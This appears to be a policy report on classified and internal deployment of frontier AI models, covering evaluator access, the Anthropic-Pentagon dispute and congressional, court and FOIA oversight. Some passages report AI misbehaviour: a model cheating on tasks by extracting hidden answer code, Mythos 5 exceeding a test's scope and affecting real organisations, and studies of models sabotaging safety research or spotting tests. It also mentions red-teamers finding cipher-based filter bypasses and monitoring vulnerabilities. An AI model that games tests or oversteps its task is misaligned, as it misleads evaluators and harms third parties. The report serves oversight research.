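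The changes in these descriptions are fewer refusals, extra training for government work and adjustable filters. Nothing suggests that the military has a secret model with much greater general ability than the ones on sale. The changes could still matter a great deal for safety. A model that helps plan an attack because someone has relaxed its filters may behave quite differently from the public model with the same name, even if both score the same on a mathematics test.

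The NSA's use of Mythos comes closer to an exclusive capability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that by late April the agency and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA did not. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The public could not buy the model, but Anthropic's partners also had it, so the government's access was not exclusive.

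### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either, but would accept no limits beyond those in US law. On February 24 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:01 pm that Friday to relax its restrictions.

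Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic refused, arguing that the law had not kept up with what AI can do, especially in combining scattered public data into a detailed picture of a person. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign firms, and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, according to Fortune (2026).

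OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. It said its contract gave stronger protection than Anthropic's original one, and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. On March 2 it added a clause against using purchased personal data to monitor Americans, which addressed part of Anthropic's objection. It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept this from OpenAI and not from Anthropic, but OpenAI's limits rely heavily on existing law, which may have made them easier to accept.

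Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

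The dispute did not completely cut the government off from Anthropic, since the NSA obtained exceptions and kept using Mythos. But it made government work look riskier to a company deciding where to deploy its models, because the Pentagon punished Anthropic over restrictions on military use, not over anything the company had released to the public.

The appeals court's reasoning could also affect how much control developers keep over classified models. If a developer's continuing influence over a model counts as a danger, agencies have a reason to demand copies that the developer cannot monitor or update. OpenAI's agreement depends on that kind of influence, which the company exercises by running filters and keeping its staff involved.

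### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of them, a research version of Claude, helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Such models prompted the staff debate over whether to keep future ones internal.

Some people see a compromise in AI companies keeping their strongest models internal and selling narrower products for science, mathematics and business. Customers would benefit from the models' capability without having the models themselves, and competitors would not have them either.

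Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Mills that it would adopt an internal-only policy. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains and uses its models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

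Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Their fear makes sense only if releasing the models makes money, which fits the earlier estimate of how much a leading developer would lose by leaving the public market.

A company keeps an internal model secret by choice. It can invite outside testers, publish the model's discoveries or put the model on sale next month, and a court can order the company to hand over records. Anthropic's mathematician published the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis for anyone to check. Once an agency uses a model in classified work, the developer may not be free to discuss that use, and an employee who reveals it may be committing a crime.

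An internal model could become a classified one through a contract or through the early access described in the executive order. Kosiba's wish for access to all the models suggests that officials would like more such access. But he did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased system, and in the December cryptography case the companies are known to have shared only findings.

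### What drove each case

The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause. Liability to people a model has harmed is only one part of legal pressure, so the last column also counts other legal burdens on release. Several cases have more than one cause, and the ranking is a judgement.

| Case | Main driver | Other likely drivers | Role of legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Danger of the capability | Commercial advantage | None reported |
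| NSA use of Mythos | State demand | Danger, since hacking skill is what the agency wants | None reported |
| Models on the Pentagon's classified networks | State demand | Commercial advantage | None reported |
| Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle | Danger of the capability | State demand | Creates a burden on release, officially voluntary |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Danger, as officials described it | Possibly hostility to Anthropic | Direct, through export law |
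| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | State demand | Danger of the capability | Possible fear of a similar order |
| Models kept internal | Danger of the capability | Commercial advantage | None reported |

Liability is not among the publicly stated reasons for any of these cases. The lawsuits over ChatGPT do involve liability, but OpenAI has kept selling the product. State investigations of the Hugging Face hack also involve it, but if anything they make internal use legally riskier.

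A company's silence about legal risk is weak evidence, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice. The timing of GPT-5.6's release is stronger evidence that fear of lawsuits did not delay it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the company put the model on general sale the next month. If fear of such suits had caused the delay, the new lawsuit should have prolonged it. OpenAI's risk of being sued had not fallen in those weeks, but the government had dropped its objection.

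Legal pressure in the broader sense is a more plausible explanation for the GPT-5.6 case. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may also have cooperated because it wanted a quick launch and refusing would have been risky.

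Commercial advantage explains more of the companies' behaviour than they admit in their statements, and they would seek it even if they faced no lawsuits. A restricted release makes the customers who get access feel privileged, and a secret review that large developers help to draft may burden their smaller competitors. The Pentagon agreements likely bring the companies revenue and influence with an important customer.

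The June export order is the only clear case of legal pressure taking frontier models off the market. It did not move them into a closed government channel, and parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 while the order was in force.

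## What outside evaluators can test once a model is classified

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside researchers work inside their offices and examine unreleased models and internal records. In some ways, these researchers could learn more about an internal model than the public can learn about a commercial one. No company or agency appears to have announced a similar arrangement for a model on a classified network. There, the agency that uses the model decides who may test it and what the testers may say afterwards.

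### What an evaluation needs

Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, but a serious external evaluation of a powerful model needs much more:

- the model itself, including a version with its safeguards off, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do;
- the safeguards and monitoring systems, to see whether a person or the model could get around them;
- logs of what the model did in training, in tests and in everyday use;
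- information about training, such as which behaviour earned rewards;
- freedom to choose the tests and follow up surprises;
- freedom to publish the results, including unflattering ones.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not consider either figure reliable. An evaluator who saw only final scores could not have told the cheating from real success.

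Evaluators also need enough runs to catch behaviour that happens only sometimes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off and the model had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that was the true rate, a tester limited to five runs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong:

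**(34 ÷ 43)⁵ ≈ 0.31**

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Few outsiders can run that many long tests, but a company's own staff may give a model that many tasks in a day, so access to logs is very important for finding rare behaviour.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require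 redactions of some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a narrower arrangement in which four organisations work on separate questions. The table gives their main terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of these from the companies' announcements.

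| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
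| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. If they find something alarming in that model, they can report it to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public, which is the limit most relevant to secret programmes. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which of its access requests OpenAI refused. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

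Other researchers have complained about the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

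Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of the work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months examining training, tests and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 5, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work.

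### How withheld evidence changed METR's view

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates what the public misses when evaluators see more than they can share. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

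The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

This review predated METR's employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, so readers learned that the missing examples were unfavourable, though they still could not judge how serious the weaknesses were. If Anthropic had used its veto, METR would have known just as much, but the public would have kept its more favourable view. An agency can normally keep the public from seeing the findings of anyone who tests a classified model.

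In November, METR had much deeper access but could show less of its evidence when it studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The company was developing its models twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

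METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts that the risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Goodwill may explain part of this openness. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the June review of GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, and the check changed none of the review's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the review as "robust formal oversight".

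### What survives as a model becomes more secret

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model conceals its mistakes from its users. The table shows what the evaluator could probably get under each kind of deployment if the developer cooperates.

| What the evaluator needs | Restricted release | Internal deployment | Classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes, by invitation; customers can also test it | Yes, by invitation | The commercial version, if there is one; the agency's version only with clearance and its permission |
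| Safeguards and monitoring | The developer's, if it agrees | The developer's, if it agrees | The agency's own safeguards are probably secret |
| Logs | Some of the developer's, subject to customers' privacy | Potentially extensive | Secret wherever they reveal what the agency was doing |
| Training information | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Perhaps for the original model, but not for later training on secret data |
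| Choice of tests | Negotiated with the developer | Negotiated with the developer | The agency decides |
| Publication | Usually, with redactions | Sometimes, with redactions | Only what the agency clears for release |

In a restricted release, the evaluator could compare the model's behaviour in tests with what customers had noticed. An internal deployment has no customers, so the evaluator depends on the company for almost everything, though the company can provide an unusually detailed record if it wants to.

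Once a model is classified, its developer loses much of its choice about what to show an outside evaluator. The developer could still show how it trained the original model, but not the agency's instructions to the model or the secret documents the agency used to retrain it. If the model had concealed a mistake during an intelligence operation, the developer might not know about it either.

### Testing by governments

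The NSA does not publish its classified tests under Executive Order 14409 or the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own scores but the public to learn nothing. Some of the people who built a model might not learn its scores either, because they lack clearances. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish at least some of their criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records.

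The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body, published some of its evaluations until officials reportedly told it to stop.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also checked whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, since a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

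AISI also reported on the Mythos 5 incident in August, although its own decision to leave internet access on had helped cause it. A government body can therefore test a powerful model with its safeguards off and still tell the public what went wrong. Public reporting is easier for AISI than for the NSA, because AISI was testing the model for safety and had no spying operation to protect.

Private access can also lead to better safeguards without much publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the testers found several ways around the filters, including disguising requests with ciphers, and the companies strengthened the filters in response.

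AISI and CAISI are external evaluators when they test a company's model for safety, because neither works for the developer or the user. The NSA isn't an external evaluator if it also uses the model, as it does with Mythos.

### Who should check the NSA's tests?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts who can catch a mistake.

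This slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the Treasury and CISA also help develop the tests. But the NSA's director makes the final decision, and the agency has an interest in the result. The government asks for early access to models that reach the threshold, so an agency that wants to see every new model has some reason to set it low, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for government sponsors. They already have secure buildings, relevant technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Restrictions on their outside work mean they do not rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision,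 as they do when independent assessors check cloud services for federal use.

This would add time and cost, but it would probably catch some technical errors. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that challenged the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of its sponsor. The public would benefit only indirectly unless the centres could publish at least some of their disagreements.

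### Why some tests should stay secret

Despite her criticism, Hickok accepts that there is a reason to classify the NSA's tests. If they were public, adversaries could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could also serve as instructions for doing it again. And a developer could train its model on published questions, so its score would no longer mean much.

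Cleared testers can also run tests that outsiders can't. They could ask a model to find a software flaw that the government knows about but has not disclosed. For some questions about nuclear weapons, the correct answer is secret, so an uncleared evaluator could not tell whether the model's answer was dangerous or simply wrong.

Each additional evaluator is a possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would probably try harder if METR held details of classified models.

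These are strong reasons to withhold test questions, working attacks and some results, but they do not justify hiding everything. In October METR revealed that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. The public could learn from this that the monitoring had weaknesses without learning how to exploit them.

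### Cleared evaluators, summaries and early tests

Outside evaluators with security clearances could test the version of a model that an agency uses, with realistic tasks and secret data. This would recover more of a normal evaluation than any other arrangement. But the agency would choose the evaluators, decide which programmes they needed to know about and review what they published. An evaluator who found a serious problem might be unable to warn anyone outside. The arrangement would work better if the evaluator could take a complaint to someone who did not run the programme, as Transluce can with OpenAI's board committee.

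Agencies could also publish summaries of secret tests. A useful summary would cover the kinds of failure the testers looked for, whether they found any, and whether the outside evaluators agreed with the agency. Readers could see where the gaps were if the evaluators could also disclose when their conclusions depended on redacted evidence, as METR does, and when the agency refused to confirm something, as Apollo is allowed to do with OpenAI. Readers would still have to trust the agency about how serious a failure was, and there might be no summary if the programme's existence was secret.

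Testing a model before it enters a classified system is probably the easiest of these measures to arrange. The developer still controls the model then, so evaluators can work under ordinary commercial terms and publish most of what they find. They should test a version with relaxed safeguards as well as the public one, since the government's copy may refuse fewer requests. OpenAI showed this is feasible by giving METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails.

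Early test results can become outdated as soon as the agency changes the model. Further training on secret documents could improve its knowledge of weapons or make it more likely to deceive. Cleared testers could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with one taken at delivery to check whether anyone had altered them. If so, they would need to repeat the original tests.

The fingerprint would not reveal a new use. An agency might buy a model to summarise reports and later connect it to a system that recommends targets. The weights, and therefore the fingerprint, would be identical, but an evaluator who had checked the accuracy of the model's summaries would know little about how often it recommended the wrong target.

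Early testing works best when the government buys a model that is also sold commercially, as it seems to in most of the known classified agreements. It would help least if legal pressure did move frontier capability into classified programmes. If a developer built its strongest model only for an agency, there might be no commercial version to test, and the agency could classify the work before training began. Outside evaluators would then get access only if the contract provided for it from the start.

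## Accountability through Congress, inspectors, courts and public records

Members of Congress, inspectors, auditors and judges can each examine parts of classified programmes, and some can demand documents that an AI company's customers will never see. But they often depend on the agency to tell them where to look, and they usually can't tell the public what they find.

| Overseer | What it can compel | Expertise | Whom it may tell |
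|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Briefings, documents and testimony | Cleared staff, mostly not AI engineers | Their own chamber, under secrecy rules |
| Armed services and defence appropriations committees | The same, plus yearly reports on special access programmes | Cleared staff who know weapons and budgets | Often only each other |
| Inspectors general | Any agency record; contractors' documents by subpoena | Auditors and investigators who know the agency | The agency's head, Congress and, in unclassified reports, the public |
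| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with exceptions for intelligence | Auditors and a science and technology team | Congress and usually the public |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Explanations and changes when the government needs its approval | Judges, legal staff and outside advisers | The government; the public if an opinion is declassified |
| Agencies' own AI officials | Tests and risk assessments inside the agency | Potentially the best | Their superiors |

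### Committees of Congress

The President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. The committees also help set agencies' budgets, so an agency that refused to explain how it used a model could lose funding.

In a covert action, the government hides its role in events abroad. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit notice of such an action to the "Gang of Eight", made up of both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Other committee members get only a general description. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A senator would have the same trouble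 judging a frontier model from a short briefing.

The Pentagon must report each year on its special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees, and notify them at least 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive, known as waived programmes, it can limit this reporting to the senior members of those committees.

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Its committees still have their legal powers, but their leaders can lose their posts. In January 2025 the Speaker of the House replaced Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, who had sometimes disagreed with President Trump.

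### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general could read the logs of a classified model, interview the officers who used it and subpoena the developer's documents. The Secretary of Defense can stop such an investigation to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress.

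In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. Acting inspectors have the same legal powers, but they have good reason to be cautious if the President can dismiss them without warning.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and can sue an agency for records. It cannot force an agency to hand over records on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence, so its powers are stronger over a Pentagon contract for an AI model than over the NSA's use of one. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, and an acting head took over.

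### The surveillance court and internal rules

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from the ordinary federal courts. The President can't fire them, so the dismissals since 2025 have affected the court less than they have affected other overseers. If the NSA wanted to use a model to search messages it had collected under the court's rules, the judges could ask how the model worked and set limits. They would have no authority over a model that planned missile strikes. Normally only the government appears before them, though since 2015 they have been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts.

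Agencies also have their own rules. President Biden's October 2024 framework for AI in national security banned some uses and required agencies to test and list high-impact ones, but officials could grant waivers. A President can replace such rules without Congress's approval, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its independent weapons-testing office by about half, to 46 people. Internal officials can inspect a classified model more closely than anyone else, but they work for the leaders who want to use it.

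### What happened with Americans' phone records

In October 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. President Bush authorised the programme on his own authority until May 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the call records were relevant because some of them would be relevant to such an investigation.

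Analysts were supposed to search only for numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. They could then look at the suspect's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. If each person had 75 new contacts, a single search could reach about 420,000 people at the last step (75³).

At first, only a few congressional leaders knew about the programme. The intelligence and judiciary committees learned more after 2006. Before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2011, the government prepared a paper explaining the programme for all members, but the House intelligence committee offered briefings instead of sharing the paper. Some members therefore voted to renew the law without knowing how the government was using it.

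In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the privacy protections had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the NSA get the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies. Confidential oversight worked here, but the violations had gone on for almost three years, and the court found out only because the government reported them.

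Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, thought the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but he could not say publicly what it was. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Three months later, the Guardian published a surveillance court order that Edward Snowden had leaked.

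The programme then changed quickly by the standards of surveillance law. People could now show that the NSA had collected their records, so they could challenge the collection in ordinary courts. In December 2013 two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about whether it was lawful. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The next month Congress ended bulk collection under that section. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request specific ones from them.

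The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had examined the programme's usefulness in January 2014. It had access to classified material and could publish its conclusions. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a man who sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end, but the other two disagreed.

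The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be useful for checking claims about AI in counterterrorism, but in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, including Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. That left one member, too few to open new investigations or issue official reports. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold.

### The suit over the AI review framework

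The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to ask four agencies for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models, the names of the companies taking part and its legal basis. It made the same requests about Gold Eagle, which the White House had announced in July as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

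In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy makes clear that it was not seeking the classified tests or the threshold for a covered frontier model. An official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some details of the framework have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that bring a closed model within its scope. According to press accounts cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a company must restrict its own employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. If those accounts are right, the review could limit internal deployment as well as release.

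By the end of August, none of the agencies had produced any records. The Office of the National Cyber Director blamed "limited resources" for the delay. Delays are common, since agencies received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But frontier models come out every few weeks or months, so a late answer may describe rules that officials have already applied to several of them. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by the end of the month.

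The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that they were almost entirely redacted. On September 15 the two sides filed a report that narrowed the request. The government still refused to produce the key documents, despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

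In a letter of October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
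| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. The official's remark in August makes a claim under it look weak but does not rule it out, because an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part and the document has not already been officially made public. Judges can read the document themselves, but they usually defer to the government's predictions of harm.

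**Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was written mainly to protect cyber threat information that companies share with officials. The Act seems a poor fit for rules the government wrote itself.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from companies' customer lists. This is probably its best argument for hiding the names, but it would not justify hiding how officials chose among them.

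**Exemption 5** protects advice and discussion within government, including communications with the President and legal advice. It fits the draft order better than the framework, because agencies generally cannot use its protection for internal discussion to hide a final policy, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government could still argue that the protection for presidential communications applies to the framework.

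Even when an exemption applies, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. It is hard to believe that a framework companies are supposed to follow has nothing in it that could be released, though only someone who has read it could be sure. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by November 6, and no later ruling has been reported.

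The index in the refusal describes messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for access before release. The first is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and the messages continued until at least mid-September. A White House official had denied in July that the White House approves companies' releases. The index supports reports that officials were approving early customers, even if they were not approving the releases themselves.

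FOIA is likely to be less useful for a classified model than for this framework. Exemption 1 would clearly apply to much of the material, and an agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that records exist. Requesters may have more success asking about ordinary use. The news organisation The War Horse is suing the Pentagon for records on how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

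### Whistleblowers with clearances

An intelligence employee or contractor who learns of a serious abuse can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, but going to the press can be a crime. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In some cases the employee can also go to the committees directly, after telling the inspector general and following instructions on how to protect classified information.

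An urgent concern can be a serious violation of law, a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion over policy. An engineer who discovered that an agency had lied to Congress about a model's failures would have a strong case, but one who thought a lawful use of the model was reckless might not. California's AI law protects some developers' employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful federal activity, and it doesn't permit anyone to disclose classified information.

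The law forbids reprisals, including revoking a security clearance, against intelligence staff and contractors who report wrongdoing. But they generally have to take complaints about reprisals to inspectors general rather than the courts, so the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general weakened both the reporting route and the protection for people who use it.

How quickly this route works depends heavily on whether officials cooperate. A 2019 complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine became public in about six weeks, after Congress demanded it. A complaint filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, reached congressional leaders only in February 2026, after a dispute over how to share such secret material. Her office called the allegations baseless.

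### Proposals to replace the framework

Members of both parties have objected to the secrecy. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking who decides whether a model is too risky to release, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026). One of the five, Mark Warner, was vice chair of the intelligence committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight. The senators may partly have wanted to force a public answer, but their letter suggests that even Congress's best-informed members lacked basic facts about the review.

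More than two dozen groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of it.

The main proposals in Congress would write new rules into law, which would make the rules themselves public:

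- Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the government could not block the release or order changes.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) would have licensed outside bodies assess the largest developers' safety practices. Its sponsors are a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan.
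- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A House draft would have GAO audit how well developers protect their models' weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Warner's bill is the most relevant to the claim because it would require developers to give the NSA the early access they now give voluntarily. The public would know about the requirement but might not learn what the agency found. Because the requirement applies before a model goes on the market, a developer might avoid it by keeping the model internal. The bill could therefore give companies a new reason to withhold their strongest models from both the public and the government.

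Congress already has some leverage over Gold Eagle. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which needed renewal in the autumn of 2026, protects companies from some lawsuits when they share details of threats with the government or each other. According to the complaint, an administration official admitted that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. The law makes it safer for companies to use a government channel, but it does not require anyone to withdraw a model from sale.

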